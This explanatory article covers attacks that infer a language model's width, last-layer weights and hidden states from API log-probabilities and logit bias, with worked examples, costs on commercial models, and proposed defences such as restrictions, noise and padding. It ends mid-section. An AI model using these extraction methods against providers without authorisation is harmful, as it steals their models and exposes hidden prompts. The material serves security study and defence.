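# Adversarial training and output restrictions as defences against inferring a model's internals from its responses

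## What can a model's responses reveal about its internals?

Most people who use a commercial AI model have only query access, which means they can send inputs and see responses. The provider runs the model on its own machines and keeps its internals private. These internals are the architecture (the number, kind and size of the layers), the weights (the numbers set by training that determine what the model computes), the intermediate results of each computation, the features the model has learned from its training data, and any reasoning it writes before it answers.

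Every response depends on the model's internals, so someone who collects enough responses can try to infer them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) wrote that an attacker may want to avoid paying for queries, learn about private training data, or evade a model that filters spam or malware. According to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, developers of large language models also justify secrecy on safety grounds, saying that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it.

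To keep others from inferring a model's internals, providers can restrict or alter what the interface returns, or train the model against an adversary.

### One query, step by step

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Carlini and colleagues describe its computation in two stages. Nearly all the layers belong to the first stage, which turns the prompt into a hidden state, *g*: a vector (a list of numbers) whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The second stage is a single matrix, *W*. Multiplying the hidden state by this matrix gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

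z = W · g

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. An image classifier works similarly, but it assigns probabilities to classes instead of tokens and runs once per image.

A language model's vocabulary usually has far more tokens than its hidden state has dimensions. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. This mismatch lets an attacker find a model's hidden dimension from its outputs.

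Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their logarithms, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The log-probabilities differ from one another by exactly the same amounts as the logits. Anyone who sees all the log-probabilities therefore knows all the logits, apart from one constant added to all of them.

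Some interfaces also let the user change the logits before the softmax. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes a logit bias option that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token. Developers ordinarily use it to ban or force a word. In the toy example, adding 3 to the last token's logit moves that token from the bottom of the list to the top. An attacker can use the same option to make unlikely tokens visible one after another.

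### What interfaces return

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks a classifier's outputs by how much information they give an attacker, from most to least: all the logits, the scores of all classes, the scores of the top few classes, the top label with its score, and the top label alone. Language models also output text and summaries, which belong at the lower end of this ranking.

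| Response | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| All logits | The raw score of every token or class |
| A few log-probabilities | The scores of the likeliest tokens only |
| One label | The likeliest class, with no score |
| Plain text | A series of tokens, each drawn from probabilities the user does not see |
| Reasoning summary | A shorter account of reasoning that the provider withholds |

The highest level of access, to a model's full set of logits, is mostly theoretical. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose interface offered it. OpenAI offers log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, although support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. At the lowest level, OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning but will return a summary on request, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. The response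 also includes the length of the hidden reasoning in tokens.

The ranking is rough and compares responses of similar size. A long plain-text answer can help someone train a copy more than a single label can, since it contains hundreds of tokens and shows how the model works through a problem.

Embedding services convert a text or image into a vector that customers use for search and for measuring similarity. That vector comes from inside the network, so the response is itself an internal representation, and restrictions on the probabilities or labels a model returns do not protect it.

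### Three ways of working backwards

Model extraction is the recovery of a model's weights or function from its responses. The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that computes the probability of a "yes" from *d* input features. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where *x* is the input, *w* holds the *d* weights and β is one further constant. Rearranged, this becomes ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker chose *x* and the interface returned *p*, so each query supplies one linear equation, and *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all *d* + 1 unknowns. If the interface returned only "yes" or "no", each query would reveal just the sign of w·x + β, and the attacker would have to search for the boundary between the two answers.

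An attacker may also aim to recover less than a whole model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats recovering high-level design details, such as whether a network contains convolutions, as a separate aim. Width is one such detail, and Carlini and colleagues note that it often correlates with a model's total number of parameters.

In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct recognisable features that the model learned from its training examples, such as the face of a person whose photographs were in the training set. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, trace the idea to a study of a model that set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In that study, an attacker with the model's output and some of a patient's other attributes could infer the patient's genetic markers. Some inversion attacks require the model's weights, while others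 need only the probabilities or labels it returns in response to queries.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish between inversion, which uses a model to obtain data, and extraction, which uses it to obtain another model. Many inversion attacks work better with access to the model's weights, as Tramèr and colleagues observed, so an attacker may first extract a copy and then invert it.

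Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a standard and usually legitimate technique, which developers use to compress their own large models into small ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says that authorised distillation may draw on the teacher's probabilities or hidden states. Outsiders who distil without permission often have to rely on covert or indirect access. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. People who do this want the teacher's ability and do not need its exact weights. They also want its hidden reasoning, because a worked solution teaches a student more than a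 bare answer does.

The terms "extraction" and "distillation" overlap in practice, since an attacker who extracts a model by training a copy on its responses is also distilling it. Researchers tend to say "extraction" when they care how closely the copy matches the original, and "distillation" when they care how capable the copy becomes.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Copying a model's behaviour is a different task from recovering its internals, and a defence against one may be useless against the other. Jagielski and colleagues capture part of the difference by distinguishing accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the correct answer, from fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, even when that answer is wrong.

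Suppose a classifier sorts 100 pictures into cats and dogs and gets 90 right. A copy that agrees with it on all 100 has perfect fidelity and 90% accuracy. If a copy instead sorted every picture correctly, its fidelity would be 90%, because it would disagree with the original on the ten pictures the original got wrong.

Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, distinguish two reasons for copying a model. A thief wants a working substitute, so would choose an accurate copy. An attacker on reconnaissance would choose a faithful copy to test attacks on, because inputs that fool it are more likely to fool the original too.

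Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester tries, so Tramèr and colleagues used two error rates. Test error is the share of disagreements on inputs that resemble the training data, and uniform error is the share on inputs drawn evenly from all possible inputs. A copy can match the original on ordinary photographs but diverge from it on random noise. The strictest standard, functional equivalence, requires the two models to agree on every possible input.

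Even functionally equivalent models can have different weights. ReLU neurons pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so doubling the weights and bias that feed one neuron and halving the weights that leave it does not change the network's output. Reordering the neurons within a layer does not change it either. As Jagielski and colleagues explain, responses can at best identify a family of networks that all behave alike. When researchers say they have recovered a model's weights, they mean weights that may still differ from the originals by changes of this sort.

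Accuracy and fidelity also call for different methods. Training a copy on the original's answers works well for accuracy but can't achieve perfect fidelity, partly because randomness in training makes even two copies trained on the same answers disagree on some inputs. High fidelity requires calculating the weights directly from patterns in the outputs, as in the logistic regression example. This calculation usually needs precise numbers, so a rule that removes them from the outputs may block it but still leave plenty of information for training a copy.

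### Two families of defence

An output restriction is any rule that makes responses carry less information. There are five main kinds:

- Omission leaves something out. For a token outside the 20 likeliest, OpenAI returns the placeholder −9999.0 instead of a log-probability.
- Rounding returns a probability of 0.67 where the model computed 0.6652.
- Alteration changes the numbers or the text, either with random noise or with distortions designed to mislead anyone who trains on them.
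- Summarising replaces a text, typically the hidden reasoning, with a shorter one.
- Rationing limits how many queries a user may send, or how often a user may combine certain options.

Each of these defences also limits honest users. Researchers, for example, have legitimate reasons to use logit bias to steer what a model writes. Providers also watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes combining such enforcement with safeguards and model training.

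Training is where the vocabulary becomes confusing, because "adversarial training" can mean three separate procedures.

Adversarial training usually means robust training, which minimises a model's errors on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause mistakes, such as a photograph with an imperceptible pattern added. Secrecy is not part of that objective, so any increase or decrease in what the model leaks is a side effect.

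Training against a simulated attacker makes secrecy an explicit goal. A second model is trained to infer the secret from the first model's outputs, while the first is trained to do its task well and keep the second's error high. A weight in the objective sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for secrecy. This training protects only against attacks like the simulated one, so it may fail if a real attacker is stronger or looks for something else.

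To train a language model on adversarial prompts, developers collect requests designed to make it disclose something, such as its hidden reasoning, and fine-tune it to make it more likely to refuse or answer safely. This training does not necessarily remove the information from the model, and it does not directly affect attacks that use log-probabilities.

### Measuring a leak, and why the choice of attack matters

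One way to judge a defence is by how much money and time an attack takes, which Carlini and colleagues measure as token cost and query cost. Token cost is the number of tokens the attacker sends and receives. It represents money, since most providers charge by the token. Query cost represents time, since most providers limit the number of queries in a given period. An attack can be fast but expensive, or the reverse. A defence that makes an attack ten times as expensive helps, though perhaps not much if the attack originally cost a few dollars. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term query efficiency for an attacker's ability to learn the most from the fewest queries.

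Other measures describe what the attacker gets:

- The error of recovered weights is the typical difference between the true numbers and the recovered ones, after the researchers have lined the two up to allow for changes that leave behaviour the same. It needs a baseline. For the final layers that Carlini and colleagues studied, random weights gave an error of about 0.02, so a good recovery has to fall far below that.
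- The share of identities reconstructed is common in work on face recognition. The attacker produces a picture for each person in the training set, and a separate recognition model judges whether it shows that person. The result depends partly on the judge.
- Attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain what they sought, for example the share of prompts that draw out a protected text. Two studies can report different rates because they count partial disclosure differently.
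- The student's score is the result that a distilled model achieves on a test. It means little without the score of the same student before distillation and its score after learning from unrestricted outputs.

Each of these figures measures a defence against one particular attack. In many evaluations, researchers run an attack from earlier work unchanged against the defended model and report that it fails. That attack may rely on a signal that the defence disturbs, while the same information remains available in another form. An adaptive attack is one that has been redesigned to take the defence into account.

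For example, suppose a provider adds fresh random noise to every probability it returns. An attack that reads each value once will fail. An attacker who knows about the noise can send the same query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the typical error to a tenth. The defence therefore makes the attack take 100 times as many queries, but a test using only the original attack would have suggested that the defence worked completely.

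Carlini and colleagues did this exercise with their own work, imagining an interface that returns only the top token's log-probability and lets users either lower a token's logit by exactly 1 or leave it alone. Their earlier method, which pushes hidden tokens to the top of the list, cannot work there. But lowering one token's logit makes every other token more likely, and the top token's gain depends on how likely the lowered token was. In the toy vocabulary, lowering the second token raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.79, while lowering the third raises it only to 0.71. The attacker can use those gains to calculate the probabilities of both hidden tokens, which the interface never returns.

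## How do token probabilities expose a language model's width and last layer?

A language model's last layer turns one vector, the hidden state, into a much longer one, the logits. This adds no information, so the logits depend on one another in a fixed pattern, which an outsider can measure by collecting enough responses. In 2024 two research groups separately used this pattern to estimate the width of commercial models. One of them also recovered the weights of two models' last layers.

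### Why logits depend on one another

The logits for a prompt *p* are z = W · g(p), where g(p) is the hidden state. The matrix W has one row for each token and one column for each hidden dimension, so a token's logit is the dot product of its row and the hidden state.

Take a model with four tokens and a width of 2, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts might then produce these values:

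| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| C | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 2, −2) |

Suppose the interface returns only the logits. Each response contains four numbers, but C's logits equal −0.4 times A's plus 0.8 times B's. The logits for any further prompt would also be a linear combination of A's and B's, because a hidden state with two entries can produce only a two-dimensional set of outputs. The attacker finds two linearly independent responses but no third, which reveals that the width is 2.

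Carlini and colleagues state the general rule as a lemma. Put the logit vectors for many prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and let its rank be the number of columns that are independent of one another. If h is the hidden dimension, then

h ≥ rank(Q)

Q is the product of W and the matrix of hidden states, and a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of Q is at most h. It equals h when both factors have rank h. In practice, the attacker needs more than h prompts, varied enough for their hidden states to span all h dimensions.

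Researchers knew about this limit on a model's outputs long before anyone used it in an attack. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) credits Zhilin Yang and colleagues with formalising it in 2017 as the "softmax bottleneck". At the time, researchers worried that a narrow hidden state restricts which probability distributions a model can express.

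Real models round their numbers, so no response is an exact mixture of the others. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation whose results, called singular values, measure how strongly a set of vectors varies along each independent direction. For the toy example, the singular values are about 6.98, 2.88 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a very small number, so the attacker would look for the steepest drop in the list. Carlini and colleagues illustrated this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of large singular values grew with the number of prompts, then levelled off at 2,048.

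Noise makes the drop in singular values less steep but doesn't necessarily hide it. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model with a width of 64, whose singular values fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th. With random noise about as large as the logits, the 64th value was only 2.56 times the next, but this was still the steepest drop. The noise interfered more with recovering the weights, where the error grew in proportion to the noise.

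### Working from log-probabilities

Commercial interfaces have returned log-probabilities, which are the logits minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), a number that is the same for every token but differs between prompts. In the toy example it is 3.49 for A, 4.35 for B and 2.77 for C. Subtracting it makes the responses also vary along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), which shifts every token's score equally. No hidden state in this model can produce that shift, so the three log-probability vectors are linearly independent, and an attacker who counted the independent vectors would report a width of 3.

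The attacker can remove the extra direction by centring each vector, which means subtracting the vector's average from each of its entries. This cancels any constant that the softmax subtracted, so prompt A becomes (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75) whether the attacker starts from its logits or its log-probabilities. After centring, C again equals −0.4 times A plus 0.8 times B, and the number of independent directions returns to 2. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses the same step, which statisticians call the centred log-ratio transform.

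The attacker also has to obtain the scores of unlikely tokens, since OpenAI's interface then returned only the five likeliest. Both groups used logit bias for this. In the version that Carlini and colleagues ran, the attacker picks the likeliest token, R, as a reference and adds a large bias B to four other tokens, which lifts them into the top five. If y stands for a returned log-probability, then for each lifted token i

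zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query yields four logits relative to R. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the width can stop much sooner, because the logits of slightly more than h tokens have the same rank as the logits of the whole vocabulary.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that an attacker can use fixed relations between the logits to recover a full output with fewer queries. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. An attacker who has worked out these relations needs only two scores from each new response to calculate the rest. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, the team estimated that this reduces the number of queries needed for a full output from at least 20,000 to about 800. The attacker has to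 work out the relations only once and can share them with others.

### Recovering the last layer and the hidden states

The same responses also reveal the last layer, up to an unknown change of coordinates. In the toy example, the attacker can take the logits of A and B as the two columns of a matrix, whose rows are then (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). This matrix equals W · G, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden states of A and B. The attacker doesn't know G, but the new matrix gives exactly the same logits as W if the hidden states change to match, with A's becoming (1, 0), B's (0, 1) and C's (−0.4, 0.8).

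The general form of this is

z = W · g(p) = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p))

for any invertible matrix G. Carlini and colleagues build their version of W · G from the singular value decomposition, which is more precise than using raw responses. They also prove that no number of queries can recover W exactly from a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, because other weights would produce identical outputs.

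Once the attacker has W · G, they can use the full logit vector for a prompt to recover its hidden state, g(p), up to the same ambiguity. There is one equation for every token and only h unknowns, so the attacker can solve for G⁻¹ · g(p). If a linear classifier can detect some property of the prompt from the true hidden states, another linear classifier can make the same predictions from the transformed ones.

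Attackers usually know their own prompts, so the hidden state mainly shows them how the model represents those prompts. But it also reflects any instructions the provider has added without showing the user, and Finlayson and colleagues note that making full outputs cheaper to obtain also makes hidden prompts cheaper to reconstruct. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that, in models with 33 to 41 layers, the top 66 to 82 logits retained much of the information in the network's internal states, including attributes unrelated to the query. Classifiers given only the top 20 logits were less accurate but still predicted many of these attributes better than chance.

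An attacker can narrow down G by using the normalisation step before the last layer. This step gives the hidden states a fixed length, so they lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. Khilar explains that finding the ellipsoid's shape leaves only an unknown rotation, which no analysis of the logits can remove. The refinement is expensive because the number of responses it needs grows with the square of the width. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) put the price at about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid also takes time proportional to the sixth power of the width. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, they roughly extrapolated that it would take thousands of years on 64 processors.

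Centred responses reveal each row of W only relative to the average row, because adding the same vector to every row changes no probability. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding can reveal the average. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between storable numbers double at each power of two. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, or of 29.875 and 27.875, which give the same probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the leading token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the other's, so the other token should win narrowly in both cases. With the higher pair, the sums reach 32, where the gaps widen, and rounding produces a tie. With the lower pair, the sums stay below 32 and the other token still wins. The attacker can therefore use the token that the model returns to distinguish the two cases.

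Using comparisons like this, Chen and Gong recovered the complete last layer, up to G, of a small model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64. The recovered weights had a typical error of about one millionth with the average row and 0.189 without it. They ran the model on their own server, which always picked the top-scoring token and accepted very precise biases. Each prompt took about 14,300 token choices, nearly all of them used for the relative logits.

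### Results on open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the attack on open models, where they could check the answers. They assumed access to full logits.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Typical weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
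| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The weight errors, measured up to G, are all far below the 0.02 that random weights would give.

GPT-2 Small was the exception on width. A direct check of its final hidden states for 10,000 prompts found that they varied along only 757 directions at the model's default numerical precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. The attack had measured the number of dimensions the model effectively uses, which can be smaller than the number in its design.

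With OpenAI's permission, the group then attacked five of the company's production models through the ordinary interface as it stood on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
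| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5 models. The researchers extracted the full last layer only from ada and babbage, with weight errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, and later deleted the data. The prices depend on an interface that offered both logit bias and log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack.

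The responses also revealed the type of normalisation used. LayerNorm, a common type, subtracts a vector's average from its entries, which removes one dimension from the hidden state. A learned offset added afterwards usually hides this loss, but subtracting the average response from each response cancels the offset, and the measured width then falls by one. RMSNorm, the main alternative, does not subtract the vector's average, so the measured width does not fall. Carlini and colleagues saw the fall in the data from ada and babbage, which matches the design of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model with largely the same architecture as GPT-3.

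Finlayson and colleagues worked at the same time, without the company's confirmation. After their method gave exact widths for several open Pythia models, they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, for less than $1,000. The interface returned slightly different numbers when they repeated a query, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They told the copies apart by the gap between the top two tokens' log-probabilities, which differed from copy to copy and did not change when they biased other tokens.

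The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers often choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have inflated the count. About 500 such outputs would explain the difference. The guess is plausible, but powers of two are a weak guide, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement directly supports an upper limit of about 4,650.

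### The layers below

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million out of roughly 7 billion. A model's width also gives some idea of its total size. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with its width of 4,096 have around that many. They noted that its total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights at a time.

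Repeating the attack one layer down does not work. The attacker now has that layer's outputs, up to G, but the layers below contain non-linear functions, so their outputs do not lie in a flat subspace whose dimensions the attacker can count. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this problem.

Khilar argues that a better algorithm would not be enough, because much of what lies below cannot be determined from the outputs. The evidence comes from a toy network with a width of 64, whose inputs varied in only 8 dimensions before passing through a non-linear layer. An attacker could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in that layer's first matrix together in suitable ways without affecting any output, because the changes acted only on directions that the inputs never used. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also changed the layer's size without affecting the outputs. The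 recovered hidden states did reveal that there was a narrow non-linear layer underneath, because they spanned 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface of only about 8. Real models take far more varied inputs, and Khilar leaves open whether the same limits hold for them.

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) describes an attack that requires more direct access to a model. The attacker feeds chosen vectors straight into one of a transformer's internal blocks and reads the block's raw output. By measuring how the output curves as the input changes, the attack recovered the directions of the block's first-layer weights in small image models. The average alignment with the true directions was 0.92 or 0.94 out of 1, depending on the model, and took 8,193 queries. Someone who can only send text and read token probabilities doesn't have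 this access, although a provider that splits a model across several machines might expose it by accident.

### Uses of a recovered last layer

The subspace that reveals a model's width also identifies the model. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in those of the checkpoints just before and after. An auditor could use this to check which model a provider is serving. If the outputs change while the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that providers might tolerate the leak because it lets customers verify what they are paying for.

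A subspace is a poor signature if someone has a motive to forge it, because anyone who has recovered it can make up outputs that fit. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues proposed checking whether outputs lie on the model's ellipsoid instead. This check takes little computation for someone who has the model's weights, but recovering the ellipsoid from responses takes a great deal. They tested outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. Even after they adjusted the outputs to fit another model's subspace, the outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the true source's ellipsoid than to the other models'. The protection depends on known forgery methods being slow, and Finlayson and colleagues do not rule out a faster one.

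A recovered last layer may also help someone build a copy. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) recovered the last layer of distilGPT-2, a small open model with 81 million parameters, and kept it fixed while they trained new layers beneath it to imitate the original's outputs. Their six-layer copy had a perplexity of 1,959, compared with 1,826 for the original. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so the original predicted the test text very badly, and a copy could come close to it without predicting well. The attack also assumed an interface that returns more unrounded logits per query than the model has hidden dimensions. The result is therefore weak evidence that a stolen last layer would help anyone copy a capable commercial model.

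The softmax bottleneck may not be the only source of low-rank structure in a model's logits. Golowich and colleagues built large tables of logits, with a row for each prompt and columns covering many possible continuations, several tokens long. These tables also had approximately low rank, which the last layer alone did not explain. In one experiment, they generated a coherent continuation of a prompt without sending that prompt to the model, by combining the model's outputs on unrelated and even nonsensical prompts. However, the tables' singular values decline gradually, with no sharp drop that would reveal the model's width.

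## What did restricting log-probabilities and logit bias achieve?

The 2024 attacks on commercial models relied on both logit bias and log-probabilities. Providers have since stopped letting users combine the two, or have withdrawn them. Measuring a model's width became more expensive as providers withdrew more, but its total size is still fairly easy to estimate from its answers alone.

### What the providers changed

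In 2023, OpenAI stopped letting users combine its "echo" option with log-probabilities. Together they had returned log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt as well as the generated ones, so one long query revealed scores at many positions. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI also stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. Users could still force an unlikely token into the output, but this no longer revealed the token's score. Google changed its interface too, though Carlini and colleagues say only that the change blocks the attack or makes it more expensive.

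OpenAI still lists log-probabilities and logit bias in its developer reference, but some of its newer models don't support log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, developers quoted an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. The entry gives no reason, so secrecy may not have been the motive. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o do return log-probabilities, but OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining versions of both on 14 January 2027.

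Other companies have restricted log-probabilities less. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a test request to every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. These endpoints included every xAI model then available and many open-weight models, whose width is already public.

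### How little the partial restrictions bought

Before the changes took effect, Carlini and colleagues had worked out what an attacker could do under more restrictive interfaces that still offered logit bias. They measured precision as the number of bits on which the recovered and true logits agree, so each extra bit halves the error.

| Log-probabilities returned | Attack | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
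|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | Compare four tokens with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top 5 | Solve for five tokens at once | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top 1, with a bias of −1 or 0 only | Lower one token and measure the top token's gain | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| None | Binary search on one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| None | Search on many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| None | The same, with better-chosen biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

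The attacks in the last three rows use only which token the model picks. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. In the vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, if the attacker adds 0.9 to the second token's logit, the model still picks the first. If they add 1.1, it picks the second, so the gap between the two logits lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The attacker can find the gap to any desired precision by repeatedly halving this interval.

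This takes about ten queries per token, but OpenAI's interface accepted biases on up to 300 tokens at once. When the model outputs one of 300 biased tokens, the attacker learns that this token's adjusted score is at least as high as each of the others, so one query gives 299 inequalities. The best version of the attack sets the biases so that every token has a similar chance of being output, because the attacker learns little from an output it could have predicted.

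Removing log-probabilities altogether therefore reduced the attacker's precision by 5 bits and made each logit about 15 times as expensive to recover. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the overall cost rose about tenfold. At that rate, the $200 they spent finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have become about $2,000, which would hardly deter a competitor.

The attack also uses close to the fewest queries possible. A response that identifies one winner out of 300 carries at most 8.2 bits of information, and placing a logit within a range of 100 to 18 bits of precision takes about 24.6 bits. If the logits are independent and evenly spread, recovering each one therefore takes at least 3 queries, and the attack needed 3.7.

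### The proposed defences and what each costs

Removing logit bias stops every attack in the table, but researchers use the option to steer what a model writes and to imitate the effect of fine-tuning without changing the model's weights.

A provider could keep part of the logit bias feature by offering a block-list of forbidden tokens. Carlini and colleagues consider this enough to prevent their attack, but it may not be if the list can be very long and the returned log-probabilities take the bans into account. An attacker can then ban the most likely tokens, read the log-probabilities of the next few, ban those too, and continue through the vocabulary. The provider can prevent this by keeping the list short or by returning log-probabilities computed before the bans.

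Forbidding users to combine logit bias with log-probabilities still lets them use either one alone. The last three attacks in the table also remain possible, so the only protection the restriction adds is the tenfold increase in cost.

Adding noise to a model's outputs makes the recovered weights less accurate but also makes the outputs less useful. Carlini and colleagues simulated noise that stays the same whenever a user repeats a prompt, so that averaging cannot remove it. The error in the recovered last layers of GPT-2, ada and babbage grew with the noise. The experiment does not show how much usefulness a provider would have to give up. Storing weights at lower precision also introduces small errors, but these are not enough to prevent the attack. Compressing Llama-7B to 8 or even 4 bits per weight changed neither the width they measured nor the number of queries they needed.

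The attack needs more logits per prompt than the model has hidden dimensions, so a provider could limit the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. On an interface that returns five scores per query, a limit of about 820 queries would hide any width up to 4,096. The provider would have to set the limit independently of the true width, or the limit would reveal it. It would also have to remember every user's prompts and pool them across accounts to catch an attacker who opens several, which creates a privacy risk. Detecting suspicious patterns of queries raises similar problems.

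Two further defences change the model. One replaces the last layer with two layers and a non-linear step between them, so that the logits no longer lie in a linear subspace with only as many dimensions as the hidden state. This works only if the intermediate vector is longer than the vocabulary. With LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would need over a billion weights, compared with 131 million in the existing last layer of LLaMA 7B. With 100,000 tokens, it would need over 10 billion.

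The other defence pads the last layer after training. The provider adds columns to the matrix *W*, at right angles to the existing ones, and appends random numbers to the hidden state before each multiplication. If the extra columns are small, the model's predictions barely change, but the singular values no longer drop off at the true width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, appear 1,024 wide.

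Padding is the least demanding of the listed defences, but it was shown to work only against the original attack. If the random numbers are fresh each time, an attacker can send the same prompt twice and subtract one response from the other. The real hidden state mostly cancels out, and the remainder reveals the false dimensions. To prevent this, the provider would need to derive the numbers from the prompt. Even then, the measured width would remain a valid upper limit on the real width.

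### Measuring width from one log-probability at a time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NightVision, an attack that does not use logit bias. It assumes an interface that returns a single log-probability for each token the model generates. NightVision estimates the model's width from those log-probabilities, then its depth (the number of layers) and total size from response times.

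The attacker needs a complete table of scores, with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, but sees a token's score only when the model generates it. Suppose repeated sampling produces tokens 1, 2 and 4 for one prompt, and tokens 2, 3 and 4 for another. Only tokens 2 and 4 have scores in both rows. Ellis and colleagues call such tokens the common set, which must contain more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions.

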